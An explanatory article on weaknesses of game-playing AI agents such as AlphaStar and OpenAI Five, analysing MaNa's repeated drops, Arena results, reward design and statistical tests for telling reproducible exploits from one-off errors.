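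$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} [\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\,] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so going round in a circle earns nothing. If $\Phi$ is zero at the end of every game, the total depends only on the starting position and cannot change which policy is best.

Leaving out extra incentives also has risks. An earlier Generals.io agent, zero v3, received such incentives through potential-based shaping. According to Straka and colleagues, its developers reported that without shaping, self-play settled on an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. The shaped version won 71.9% of games against the unshaped one. However, the 2026 agent learned from wins and losses alone and led the public rankings for two months, so a sparse reward does not always lead to reckless attacks. It is hard to say what prevented them, because the newer agent also had a different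 network and training procedure.

### Waiting, reacting and the interface

As part of each action, AlphaStar decides how long to wait before it observes the game again, which it first learns to do from human replays. Its units carry on with their existing orders in the meantime. David Silver, one of the project's leaders, said in January 2019 that the agent observed the game every 250 milliseconds on average. Computing an action took another 50 milliseconds and communicating with the game took 50 more, so the average reaction time was 350 milliseconds.

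In the later version, the average wait was 370 milliseconds, but a single wait could last several seconds. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may therefore react late to unexpected situations.

The average wait understates the problem. Suppose an agent waits 0.2 seconds nine times and 2 seconds once. The average is 0.38 seconds, but the long wait takes up more than half of the total. An attack that starts at a random moment will probably fall within the long wait, and if it does, the agent will take another second on average to notice. Waiting is often sensible when nothing is happening, so the danger is greatest when an opponent acts at a moment when agents in training rarely did.

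Live play added a further delay of about 110 milliseconds that was absent from training. An agent that had learned to respond to the current position was therefore acting on a slightly old one. An army could turn to meet a raid as the raiders left, then turn back as they returned. The delays are well documented, but their link to pointless movement is conjecture.

Limits on how fast an agent can act also affect what it learns. According to Vinyals, early agents with very low limits did not attempt detailed control of their units. In DeepMind's later experiments, much tighter limits and looser limits both made the agents weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents may have refined their control of units instead of learning a variety of strategies.

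### One reply for different situations

No agent can practise every position, so it has to carry lessons over from one to another. Suppose the agent learns from action $a$ in situation $s$, with a step of size $\eta$. In another situation $s'$, the log-probability of the same action changes by approximately

$$\eta\, A(s,a)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s').$$

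The dot product is large when the network processes the two situations in similar ways, which helps if they call for the same response. But if a single transport ship and a full attack produce the same early signs, an agent that has learned to bring its whole army home against the attack may do the same against the transport.

Unintended behaviour usually results from both gaps in training and poor generalisation. When an agent meets a situation it hasn't trained on, it applies what it learned in other situations, even where that works badly. In the Smash Bros. case, the agent may have had no good answer to crouching because it lacked practice against it, but its particular response, staying away and falling off the far side, came from what it had learned in other positions.

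Agents often keep only part of their skill in unfamiliar conditions. The Smash Bros. agent trained with one character on one stage and played much worse when either changed. AlphaStar did better. Vinyals said that agents trained on one map were accidentally run on all the competitive maps for an internal ranking, and that they remained strong, though below their usual level. These tests measure a general loss of skill, not whether an agent mistakes one specific situation for another, so the idea that such a mistake caused any particular StarCraft glitch remains a conjecture.

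### Telling the causes apart

When an agent's army keeps turning back, as AlphaStar's did in its loss to MaNa, the cause could be a gap in training, late reactions or a response suited to a different threat. Researchers can test these explanations by changing one factor at a time, because each predicts a different result.

| Suspected cause | What to change or measure | Result that would support it |
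|---|---|---|
| Gap in training | Count the situation in training games, then add opponents who create it | It was rare, and practice improves the reply |
| Indifferent reward | Retrain with a small cost on time or actions | The habit fades and the win rate holds |
| Imitation | Measure the habit in the imitation-only version | It is already present at a similar rate |
| Added incentive | Retrain without the bonus | The habit fades |
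| Timing | Shorten the longest wait of the frozen agent | The mistake disappears without retraining |
| Poor generalisation | Alter one feature of the situation at a time | The reply stays the same when it should change |

The test for imitation needs to be run alongside the test for a reward that doesn't discourage useless commands. A penalty on actions would reduce these commands wherever they came from, so its success would not show that the reward had created them. If the imitation-only version already repeats its orders, the habit came from people and training with the reward did not remove it. If it does not, self-play produced the habit. DeepMind had a suitable agent for this comparison, an imitation-only AlphaStar that it froze and tested on Battle.net.

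The penalty must also be very small. Vinyals said that the January 2019 agents took about 1,000 actions in an average game. A penalty of 0.0001 per action would add up to 0.1 over a game, equivalent to five percentage points of win rate, and might teach the agent to stop scouting. A penalty of 0.00001 would be safer. Penalizing each action would do little about a marching army, which needs only an occasional order, so marching should be penalized by time or distance instead.

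*Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2020) proposes a reward for board games that makes early wins worth more than late ones. An agent with this reward also tries to lose as late as possible, so it could stop dawdling in won games but start stalling when it is losing.

A larger change to the reward can do more damage. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) tested a Go agent that had learned to maximise its points margin instead of its chance of winning. It lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur, although it had held a clear advantage in several. The new reward discouraged the agent from wasting points but also encouraged it to take bad risks. In balanced positions, it repeatedly tried to increase its lead when a narrow win would have been enough, and lost by attacking too aggressively.

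Straka and colleagues ran one of the few recent comparisons that change only the reward. They trained four agents with potential-based shaping and four without, each on one graphics processor. The shaped agents led by an average of 150 Elo after 24 hours and 90 after 48, by which time the best unshaped agent had overtaken two of them. This is good evidence that shaping speeds up early learning in that game. But the researchers compared playing strength, and a habit that rarely loses an agent the game hardly affects its Elo rating. Tracing the origin of such a habit would require the same experiment with a direct measure of the habit, such as the distance an army travels between battles.

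## MaNa's win over AlphaStar: an army drawn back and forth

On 24 January 2019, DeepMind presented AlphaStar in a live broadcast from London. The broadcast mostly showed recordings of the ten games that the agents had won in December. At the end, MaNa played one live game against a new agent and won. The agent's army repeatedly broke off its attack and returned to its base to deal with the same small raid.

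### How the game went

The agent began by sending oracles, flying units that are good at killing workers, into MaNa's base. MaNa answered with a small raid of his own, but viewers who discussed the game afterwards thought the agent had come out ahead, with a higher income and a larger army. One viewer counted three bases for the agent and two for MaNa. The agent's army was mostly stalkers, a basic ranged unit.

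*Human Ingenuity Beats AI's Machine Precision*, a column in The Escapist, describes how the agent's army was on its way to MaNa's base when MaNa flew a couple of units into the middle of the agent's base. He used a warp prism, the Protoss transport, and other viewers identified its passengers as immortals, armoured units that do heavy damage to stalkers. The agent marched its entire army home. When the army arrived, MaNa picked up his units and flew away. The army set out again, MaNa returned, and the army turned back once more. The column does not give the number or timing of these cycles. One viewer thought the agent played very well for about eight minutes and seemed to have no plan after nine, which gives a rough time for the change.

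MaNa could time his raids because he had an observer, an invisible flying scout, watching the army. Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* reports that the commentator Artosis pointed this out during the game and said MaNa could gain an advantage if he kept luring AlphaStar back. Synced says MaNa did the luring with stalkers, but in the other accounts he used the warp prism.

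The Escapist lists four better responses the agent could have made: leave a few units at home, build fixed defences, build one or two flying units to shoot down the transport, or ignore the raid and attack. According to the column, the raiders would have done some damage but posed no serious threat. Viewers noticed that the agent ordered more oracles, which cannot shoot at flying units, when a phoenix could have chased the transport, a warp prism. They also noticed that it did not split its stalkers to trap the transport when it had the chance.

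Meanwhile, MaNa built a larger army with many immortals and better weapon upgrades. When he attacked, the commentators wondered where AlphaStar's units were. The pseudonymous writer gwern, who took notes during the broadcast, thought a whole group of them walked past MaNa's army without fighting. This was a separate failure from the trips home, because AlphaStar's army now faced a full-scale attack and still did not respond properly.

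### A model of the cycle

A simple rule can produce this marching. In a made-up example, an army needs 60 seconds to cross the map and follows the rule "go home if a threat is visible, otherwise attack". The opponent drops a few units in the army's base whenever the army is halfway across, and removes them when it gets home.

| Time | Where the army is | Threat visible? | What the army does |
|---|---|---|---|
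| 0 s | Home | No | Sets out |
| 30 s | Halfway | Yes | Turns back |
| 60 s | Home | No | Sets out |
| 90 s | Halfway | Yes | Turns back |
| 120 s | Home | No | Sets out |

After ten minutes, the army has marched far enough to cross the map ten times and is back where it started. The drop does not have to come exactly halfway. If it comes when the army is $d$ seconds from home, the cycle lasts $2d$ seconds, and the army never arrives as long as $d$ is less than 60. The raiders have the base to themselves for half of each cycle, whatever the value of $d$.

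Each decision to turn back can look reasonable on its own. Suppose ignoring the raid would lower the agent's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, while a one-minute delay would lower it by 3. If the raid will not happen again, the army should go home. But if going home leads to $m$ such delays in total, they lower the chance of winning by $3m$ points, and the army should keep going if $m$ is 4 or more. The agent therefore has to predict whether the raids will continue, and the number of earlier raids is good evidence.

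Suppose we change the rule so that the army goes home because of a drop at most twice. The army turns back at 30 and 90 seconds, sets out for the third time at 120 seconds, ignores the next drop and reaches the enemy base at 180 seconds.

Leaving defenders behind is even faster. If they can handle the raiders, the rest of the army doesn't need to turn back and arrives after 60 seconds, but its attack is weaker. In Lanchester's square law, a simple model of ranged combat, an army's strength grows with the square of its size. A player who sends 16 of 20 units therefore attacks with $(16/20)^2 = 64\%$ of the army's full strength. An agent whose training opponents rarely raided its base could therefore have learned to keep its army together.

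The agent's weights were frozen, but its memory, a recurrent network with three layers of 384 units, could have carried something like $n$ from one raid to the next. The Escapist is therefore only partly right to blame the repetition on the agent's inability to learn during a game.

To break the cycle, however, it also had to act differently when $n$ was high. In terms of the policy, the probability

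$$\pi_\theta(\text{go home} \mid \text{threat}, n)$$

has to fall as $n$ rises. Training teaches this only if the agent plays enough games with repeated raids and does better in them when it keeps attacking. If its opponents seldom raided more than once, it had little chance to learn what a fourth raid meant, even if its memory held a perfect record of the first three.

Memory can also cause a different mistake. An agent might remember that the transport is still nearby in the fog, treat it as a threat, and keep its army at home, so its attack would still never arrive.

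### Competing explanations

The day after the broadcast, David Silver said that MaNa seemed to have found and exploited a weakness, but that it was hard to tell whether the camera, the shorter training, different opponents or something else had caused it. So much had changed since December that the matches are difficult to compare.

| | MaNa's December games | The January game |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent saw | All visible units on the map at once | One screenful at a time |
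| Training | A league that ran for 14 days | 7 days, against that league |
| Agents MaNa faced | Five, for one game each | One new agent |
| MaNa's earlier games against AlphaStar | None before the first | Five |
| Result | 5–0 to AlphaStar | 1–0 to MaNa |

In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) names the camera and the short training as the most likely causes. He thought the new agent was worse than its predecessors at handling events on opposite sides of the map, and less likely to split its army. With a camera, it had to remember what was happening elsewhere instead of seeing it all the time. In the fourth December game against MaNa, an earlier agent without a camera controlled stalkers on three fronts at once.

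The camera does not explain everything, though. If the agent had failed to see the raids, it should have reacted late or not at all, but it reacted with its whole army. The camera could still have made it harder to command two groups in different places.

TLO's account also suggests that the problem predated the camera. After the games, he said that AlphaStar often pulled back a large part of its army to deal with a small amount of harassment. If the December agents did this too, the camera cannot have caused it. But TLO was speaking about the agents in general and had just watched the January game, so he may have had that game in mind.

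Korzekwa notes that the January agent had trained for only seven days, about as long as the agents that played TLO. In DeepMind's league, the TLO agents lost 94% of their games against the ones that later beat MaNa, a gap of about 480 Elo points. This suggests that the January agent was much weaker than the ones MaNa had faced before.

By DeepMind's own ratings, however, the camera agent was as good as the agents that had beaten MaNa. The ratings use MMR, Blizzard's matchmaking rating for players. A chart of the league marks the win over TLO at about 5,500 points and the win over MaNa at nearly 7,000. The camera agent passed 7,000 within its week of training, probably because it practised from the start against a league that was already strong. But its rating came from games against other agents, so the rating would not reveal a weakness that those agents never exploited. Short training might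 have left such a weakness in an agent that was strong overall.

DeepMind's agents favoured different units, and this one relied on stalkers and oracles. Several earlier agents had built phoenixes. According to one viewer's account of the fifth December game, a phoenix caught MaNa's warp prism and helped prevent this kind of raid. Perhaps MaNa's trick would have failed against that agent.

Korzekwa also considers that the agents may have had such flaws all along and that MaNa needed a few games to find one. Without access to the training games, outsiders cannot tell whether any opponent in the league used repeated drops. If none did, more training would not help.

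Korzekwa finds some support for this in games from the summer of 2019, when a later version of AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net. In games that players published, opponents they believed were AlphaStar trapped themselves in their bases with their own buildings, crowded into dangerous passages to reach a single well-placed enemy, and stuck with failing plans. But the players had to identify the agent themselves, which they did partly by noticing that it never used control groups, the hotkeys with which people select their units. The later version's mistakes were also different, so they do not show that the December agents would have fallen for MaNa's drops.

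A training gap explains how such a highly rated agent could respond so badly. It is also compatible with the other explanations, since a new agent with a week's training had less time to encounter unusual tactics. The gap is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed main cause.

MaNa also had some experience of AlphaStar by January. Fortune (2019) quotes TLO, who wrote that AlphaStar was very hard to play because it was so unlike a human and its opponents had no experience of it. MaNa said that in December, when he saw the agents build many production buildings early, he feared an immediate all-out attack and defended too much at the expense of his economy. He had since realised that they always kept an economy to fall back on. He had also practised one of their habits, building workers without a pause, and thought it helped him in the live game. He might therefore have done better in January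 even against the December agents.

### Did the drops decide the game?

MaNa put more weight on the agent's choice of units. Asked about AlphaStar's worst quality, he named its stubbornness about advancing to better technology. He said it was so convinced it could win with basic units that it built hardly anything else, and that this did not work in the exhibition game. A poster in *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a StarCraft forum discussion, reports that MaNa said in his own video that the immortal drop did not win him the game. This report is second-hand but consistent with his emphasis on the units.

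Immortals normally beat stalkers. In the fourth December game, the agent overcame this disadvantage by controlling its stalkers with extraordinary precision and attacking from three sides. The January agent did not repeat this. Viewers thought it controlled its stalkers less well, and some also pointed out that the stalkers lacked blink, an upgrade that would have let them teleport a short distance out of danger. On this view, an army of basic stalkers would have lost to MaNa's immortals even without the trips home.

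But the drops may have given MaNa the time he needed to build those immortals. If the stalkers had attacked when they first set out, they would have met a smaller army. AlphaStar could therefore have lost the final battle because of its poor choice of units, with the drops delaying that battle until MaNa had enough immortals to take advantage. MaNa's reported remark does not rule this out, because the drops could have been necessary for his win without being enough to secure it.

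Players could test part of this. StarCraft II lets people take over a game from a chosen point in a replay, so two professionals of similar strength could start just before the first drop, with one of them in AlphaStar's place. If that player usually won by continuing the attack, turning back was probably a serious mistake. The test would have to allow for the agent's more accurate control, which a human could not reproduce.

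### What one game can establish

The game is good evidence that AlphaStar repeated a bad response, rather than making a single unlucky choice among its possible actions. MaNa set up much the same situation again after the army first turned back, and got much the same result. He appears to have done so deliberately, using an observer to help him choose the moment.

However, these repetitions are not independent tests. They all happened on one map, against one player, after the same opening and with the same armies, and the agent's memory carried over from one raid to the next. Several trips home in one game are therefore much weaker evidence of how often the trick works than one trip in each of several games would be.

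The tactic would probably have worked again if MaNa had brought about the same situation in a second game, because the frozen agent would have been just as likely to send its army home. But he might not have reached that situation, since the agent might have built a phoenix or won with its early oracle attack.

DeepMind published the replays of all eleven games, which record only the commands each player gave. Anyone can watch the army turn around, but outsiders would have needed the agent itself to find out what it would have done if the raid had come ten seconds later or a few stalkers had stayed at home. DeepMind did not release the agent, so spectators could only guess how a longer series would have gone. One poster in *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* thought that MaNa would win 100–0 after some practice, while another viewer expected the agent to win six or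 seven games out of ten.

On this evidence, the behaviour was probably a weakness of that particular agent. Nobody publicly tested MaNa's trick in a second game, so it remains unknown whether he had found an exploit.

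## Telling a reproducible exploit from a one-off error

To show that they have found an exploit, players have to describe what triggers it, win more often with that trigger than without it, and repeat the result in new games. A win and a plausible explanation aren't enough, because people who play often enough against a strong agent will win some games and can usually say what they think made the difference.

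### What has to recur

The description of an exploit should let someone else reproduce the trigger. "AlphaStar defends badly" is too vague. "Fly two units into its base when its army is halfway across the map" is precise enough for someone to try it and see whether it works.

A trick works if it raises a player's win rate above that player's usual rate. A professional who wins 60% of games with or without the trick gains nothing from it. If an amateur's win rate rises from 1% to 20%, the trick works, even though the amateur still loses most games.

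Let $p_0$ be the player's ordinary chance of winning. If the trick makes no difference, the chance of winning at least $k$ of $n$ games is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p_0^{\,j}\,(1-p_0)^{n-j}.$$

The table gives the smallest number of wins in ten games that luck alone would match or beat less than 1% of the time.

| Ordinary win rate | Wins needed in ten games |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2 |
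| 10% | 5 |
| 25% | 7 |
| 50% | 10 |

A weak player can therefore show quickly that a trick works, while a strong player needs a longer series or a very lopsided one.

In practice nobody knows $p_0$ exactly, and it rises as the player gets used to the agent. Playing games with and without the trick in random order would separate the effect of the trick from that of practice. The game in which the player discovered the trick should not count, because the player would not have noticed the trick if it had failed. If 1,000 people each try a useless trick in ten games, on average up to ten of them will pass a test at the 1% level, but hardly any of those would pass again in ten new games.

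The new games also need new random seeds, the numbers from which a program generates its random choices. Because the agent draws its actions at random, a trick may work under one seed and fail under another, and replaying the same game from the same seed adds no evidence. Other conditions, such as which side the agent plays, should vary too. In a Reddit question-and-answer session that gwern archived, an OpenAI engineer put OpenAI Five's win rate about 5% higher when it played as Radiant, one of the two sides in Dota 2, than as Dire. A team that tried its trick only against Dire would slightly overestimate how well the trick works.

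Repeats within one game, such as MaNa's raids, count for much less than repeats in separate games. If an opponent uses a trick $m$ times in one game, the repeats are worth roughly

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent trials, where $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how alike the results within a game are. With five raids and $\rho = 0.8$, that comes to 1.2 trials. The true correlation between MaNa's raids was probably high. One success can also create the chance for the next, since an army that ignored the first raid might win before there was a second.

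An exploit that passes these tests may still work only for very skilled players, on one map or against one version of the agent. These limits help identify the cause. If the exploit works on several maps, the agent has not simply misjudged one position. If it works on separately trained versions, the likely cause is the training method or the interface rather than one set of weights. Some agents also include hand-written scripts. Greg Brockman of OpenAI, quoted by ONE Esports, called the scripted components of OpenAI Five a clear weakness "that won't change with training", so a trick against a script should work on every version that uses it.

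### Three ways to beat the 2017 bot

At The International in August 2017, OpenAI let people try to beat its one-against-one Dota 2 bot by any means they liked. They played over 1,000 games, and OpenAI reported three types of successful methods. It did not report how many people tried each type or how often it worked, so the criteria can only sort them roughly.

In **creep pulling**, the player went deep into the bot's territory, between its second and third towers, just as its new creeps appeared, and got them to chase him. He repeated this until dozens of creeps were following him around the map. The bot's tower eventually fell, presumably because the creeps that should have protected it were elsewhere. This is the clearest exploit of the three. The trigger is easy to describe, and the method seems to need more patience than skill. A competent human would probably notice that no creeps were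 arriving and go back to deal with the intruder. The bot had probably never practised a response to this in self-play.

Another method used two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, which made the player much faster than the bot at the start of the game. The player used this speed to get an early kill, and a second kill won the game. This case is less clear because the items would give the same advantage against a person. But the bot had trained only against a few dozen sets of items that OpenAI had approved, and OpenAI said its remedy would be similar to the one it used after Pajkatt won with an early wand. That suggests the bot had not learned to keep its distance from an opponent this fast. Players could test this by using the two items against humans as strong as the bot. If they won far more often against the bot, the method would be an exploit.

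The last method was to hit the bot with three to five razes, a damaging spell, in quick succession at level 1. OpenAI said this took a lot of skill and several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 managed it. By OpenAI's figures, 58% of players were rated below 3,000 and 99.99% below 7,500. A player who can land that many razes in a row will kill most human opponents too, so this looks like good play. It would be an exploit only if the bot was much worse at dodging razes than a human of its strength, which a comparison of hit rates would show.

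Pajkatt's win shows how an explanation can make thin evidence more convincing. He won one of his three games against that Monday's version by luring the bot into a fight and then healing himself with the magic wand and other items. One win in three is unremarkable for a top professional, but OpenAI pointed out that the bot usually judged very well who would win a fight and had never faced an early wand. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI could have tested it before retraining the bot by running ten more games, half of them without the wand.

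Calculating a success rate requires counting failed tricks as well as successful ones. OpenAI reports only one failed trick by name, an attempt by the player SirActionSlacks to distract the bot with couriers, the animals that deliver items to heroes.

OpenAI also argued that in the five-against-five game such tricks would not be exploits "at all", because the bot would have to cope with situations it had never seen. That is a reasonable standard for designers, but a trick that reliably makes a strong agent play badly is still an exploit, whether or not they should have prepared for it.

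### OpenAI Five Arena

Two years later, OpenAI ran a public test of OpenAI Five called Arena. It said beforehand that it wanted to learn to what extent the system was "exploitable or can otherwise be reliably beaten". Anyone could enter a team from 18 to 21 April 2019. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, the bots did not learn during the event, so a method that won on the first day could be tried again on the last day against the same policy.

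Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games, of which OpenAI Five won 7,215 and lost 42. That is a loss rate of 0.58%. However, they counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins for the bots, because people often quit when they were losing. Without those games, the rate is

$$\frac{42}{7257 - 3140} \approx 1.0\%.$$

GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports 4,075 wins, which excludes abandoned games, and a 99.4% win rate, which includes them. Which method is better depends on why people quit. Most of those who left mid-game were probably going to lose, which favours including abandoned games. But some left right after the teams chose their heroes, before any play.

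Both rates are averages over teams that differed enormously. Twenty-nine teams took all 42 wins, and one of them won ten games in a row. If every team had had the same 0.58% chance in every game, back-to-back wins would have been very rare. The number of times that a team played another game after its previous one was $7{,}257 - 3{,}193 = 4{,}064$, so the expected number of back-to-back wins is

$$4{,}064 \times 0.0058^2 \approx 0.14.$$

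The team with ten wins accounts for nine repeat wins. Other teams may also have won repeatedly, but the published counts conflict. GamesBeat lists four teams with two straight wins and three teams with three. If one team won ten games and each of the other 28 won at least once, only four wins are left over, too few for all those streaks. Four would be enough for one team with three wins and two teams with two, which would also fit WIN.gg's mention of just two teams with streaks of three or more.

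At a 1% chance per game, a team wins ten games in a row with probability

$$0.01^{10} = 10^{-20},$$

so this was not an average team having a lucky weekend. For a team that wins half its games, the probability is $0.5^{10}$, or about 1 in 1,000. For a team that wins 90%, it is about 35%. The streak is strong evidence that the team had a high chance of winning, but it would look exactly the same whether that chance came from a trick or from skill.

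Skill mattered in Arena. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, was the first to win, in a 45-minute game. GamesBeat reports that the 115 players who beat the bots had an average rating of 6,500. But skill alone would probably not have produced ten straight wins, since the world champions OG had lost both of their games a few days earlier.

### What the ten-win team did

ONE Esports describes a consistent strategy in which the team avoided large fights and split-pushed, attacking buildings in different parts of the map so that the enemy could not defend them all. Its players also killed the bots' creeps before the creeps reached the base. Buildings in Dota 2 take much less damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so this kept the bots from breaking in. The players used invisibility to escape ambushes and to attack buildings and get away. Once the bots' ancient was exposed, the players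 destroyed it quickly with items that increase damage to buildings, because the bots were slow to defend it.

This meets most of the criteria for an exploit. Another team could follow the description, and the method worked in ten separate games against a frozen agent. But nobody published the team's win rate against OpenAI Five with a conventional strategy, or how many games the team lost before settling on this method.

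Split-pushing is also a normal answer to an opponent who moves as a group, but that doesn't rule out an exploit. A good human team would send someone home to protect the ancient and buy items that reveal invisible heroes. If the bots did neither in game after game, they were playing far below their usual level, and their opponents could cause this whenever they wanted.

The weakness may predate the version in Arena. Berner and colleagues write that, early in training, OpenAI Five went for large fights instead of gathering resources, and fell far behind when the enemy avoided fights. Later versions learned to gather resources when they were losing, but still relied heavily on group battles. The ten-win team may have exploited what remained of this early weakness, but the comparison is loose because the paper does not mention split-pushing.

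It is less certain that other players could use the method. People shared the bots' weaknesses on Reddit and Discord during the event. If the method had been easy to copy, wins should have become common by the end, but fewer than 1% of teams ever won. WIN.gg reported that three teams beat the bots in the first 1,000 games. If each won once, the win rate was 0.3% in those games and about 0.6% afterwards. Much of that increase came from the ten-win team, and the rest is small enough that it could be due to chance.

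Brockman concluded that nobody had found "easy-to-execute exploits" of the kind found in hand-programmed bots. The evidence supports that claim as worded, but it doesn't show that OpenAI Five had no exploits, because Arena was a limited search for them. Teams played 2.3 games each on average, too few for most to test anything twice. Before Arena opened, a commenter in a discussion started by gwern had pointed out that professional teams had no prize money to play for and little reason to study a version of Dota 2 with only 17 heroes. Another noted that the 17 did not include the heroes best suited to split-pushing. With those heroes, the method might have been easier to copy.

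Players also reported weaknesses without giving any count of wins. The hero Earthshaker has a spell, Fissure, that raises a wall heroes cannot walk through. In the Reddit session, a user wrote that the bots could not see this wall and discovered it only when they tried to move and went somewhere unexpected. The same user said the bots walked into Shrapnel, a spell that damages everyone in an area, and left only after they were hurt. An OpenAI engineer agreed and added that the team would inevitably forget to give the bots some observations.

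Unlike the ten-win team's strategy, the Fissure report has a precise trigger and a convincing cause, but it has no success rate. A bot that cannot see a wall may get trapped behind it for a few seconds, but Fissure is designed to trap opponents and traps humans too. To show that it was an exploit, a team would need to win more often with Earthshaker than with other heroes, and that advantage would need to be larger against the bot than against humans.

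### What a 10–0 record rules out

The same arithmetic applies when the agent is the one with the unbeaten record. If an agent loses each game with probability $q$, it wins ten in a row with probability $(1-q)^{10}$. The largest $q$ that gives a streak like this at least a 5% chance is

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26.$$

An agent with a 10–0 record could still have a true loss rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. To bring that limit down to 1%, the agent would have to win 299 games without a loss. By the same reasoning, the ten-win team in Arena probably had at least a 74% chance of winning each game. That estimate is somewhat high because people noticed the team only after it had won ten games.

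The calculation assumes that $q$ stays the same and that no game affects another. AlphaStar's ten wins in December 2018 fit these assumptions poorly. MaNa played five different agents once each, and a single win only limits an agent's loss rate to at most 95%. At best, the 26% describes the whole group of agents against professionals facing them for the first time.

An agent's past record puts no limit on how often it will lose once opponents adapt. If a player loses ten games and finds a trick in the eleventh, the first ten games don't help predict the twelfth. A longer record doesn't solve this, because if nobody in the first thousand games knows the trick, those games only measure how the agent does against people who don't know it.

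OpenAI's 2017 bot provides a small example. The version of 9 August beat Arteezy 10–0. The next day, Sumail won two of three games against the same version. Arteezy had said that Sumail might figure the bot out. If all 13 games had been equally hard for the human, both of the bot's losses would have fallen among Sumail's three games only about 4% of the time. Sumail may have been the better player, or he may have learned from playing a newer version of the bot, which had just beaten him 6–0. Three games are too few to tell which explanation is right, but they show that Arteezy's ten losses were a poor guide to how the next opponent would do.

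### What AlphaStar's anonymous games could not test

Vinyals and colleagues used AlphaStar's games on Battle.net for a different purpose, to test three versions of the agent: one that had only imitated humans, one from the middle of its league training (after 27 days), and the final one (after 44 days). These played 30, 60 and 30 games respectively for each of the three races, or 90, 180 and 90 in total (The Register, 2019). Blizzard's matchmaking system chose the opponents.

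The aim was to estimate a rating. In the model that Vinyals and colleagues used for the final version, an agent with rating $r$ beats an opponent with rating $r_i$ with probability of about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r - r_i}{568}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a rating difference into a probability. The result depends only on the two ratings. The model also treats games as independent, so that a player who has already met the agent five times has no advantage over one who has not. This is sensible when nobody knows who they are playing. It fails in precisely the case of an exploit, where an opponent wins far more often than the ratings predict and keeps doing so.

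DeepMind tried to keep its agent anonymous. Scientific American reports that after 50 games, players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, then watched the replays and saw actions that would be nearly impossible for a human. DeepMind stopped testing the midpoint version while its rating was still rising, and used several accounts for the final version to make it harder to recognise. Anonymity made the rating more reliable, but it also kept people from studying the agent and requesting a rematch to try the same thing again.

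| | AlphaStar's final version on Battle.net | OpenAI Five in Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Did opponents know what they were playing? | Mostly not | Yes |
| Could they come back with the same trick? | Only by chance | Yes |
| Games | 90 | 7,257 |
| What the result measures | Strength against unprepared players | Strength against people looking for flaws over four days |

Vinyals and colleagues write that their conditions "do not directly measure" how far opponents could exploit AlphaStar under repeated play. They did find that AlphaStar's wins and losses followed the rating model closely, which is evidence against a flaw that many ordinary opponents would run into, but weak evidence against a rarer one. If 2% of unprepared opponents stumbled on a winning trick, there would be a 55% chance that none did so in 30 games with one race. Even if one did, the loss would not stand out, since the final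 version lost 29 of its 90 games.

A test for exploits would reverse most of these choices. A few strong players would know they were facing one frozen version, study its replays and play dozens of games each against it. Trained opponents could play thousands more.

### Which version played the game?

AlphaStar did something puzzling in one of the Battle.net replays that DeepMind published. Playing Terran, it had trapped its new units by surrounding them with its own factories. Terran players can lift such buildings into the air and move them, but AlphaStar destroyed one of the factories and immediately started rebuilding it in the same place, before the units had left.

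People discussing a video of the game disagreed about what it meant. One guessed that the version trained only by imitation had played it. Humans rarely wall themselves in, so that version would have had few examples of how to get out. Another then found the replay file, whose name showed that the midpoint version had played.

It matters which version made the mistake, because a gross mistake by the imitation-only version would not be very surprising. The midpoint version, however, was in the top 0.5% of players, and its mistake shows that 27 days of league training had not reliably taught the agent to free its own units. The person who had made the first guess accepted this and added that the final version would probably make the same kind of mistake, since its rating was not much higher. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody in the discussion pointed to a game in which the final version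 did.

The name OpenAI Five can cause the same confusion because it covers networks that changed over ten months. The version that beat OG in April 2019 won 99.9% of its games against the one that had lost to professionals in August 2018, so a trick that worked on the older version might have been useless by the time of Arena. Later in 2019, Berner and colleagues trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch. It won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, but they did not report whether split-pushing worked against Rerun. A useful report of an exploit therefore includes the replay and names the exact version of the agent and of the game, the map, the side or race, and the player's strength.

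Even with the version settled, the trapped units may have been a one-off error. Outsiders cannot run the agent again, but they can check the other 59 games that the midpoint version played as Terran. If none of them contained a similar mistake, the true rate would probably be below 5% per game. If several did, outsiders could then check whether the opponents had caused the mistakes.

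## Searching for exploits and measuring exploitability

Anyone who can run a frozen agent can search it systematically for weaknesses by training an opponent to beat it, starting games from thousands of different positions, or tampering with what it sees. Such a search can also measure how exploitable the agent is. Outsiders could not run AlphaStar, so they could not test it this way.

### Exploitability and the best response

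In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Let a win count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and let $u(o,\pi)$ be the average result of an opponent who uses policy $o$ against an agent with policy $\pi$. The **best response** to $\pi$ is the $o$ that makes this result as high as possible. The **exploitability** of $\pi$ is how much the best response gains compared with perfect play:

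$$e(\pi) = \max_{o}\, u(o,\pi) - v.$$

Here $v$, the value of the game, is the opponent's average result when both sides play perfectly. It is 0 if the game is symmetric. *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built on fighting games, defines exploitability this way. A perfect policy has an exploitability of 0, the minimum.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The opponent can expect the following results.

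| Opponent plays | Wins | Draws | Losses | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| Paper | 50% | 25% | 25% | +0.25 |
| Scissors | 25% | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |

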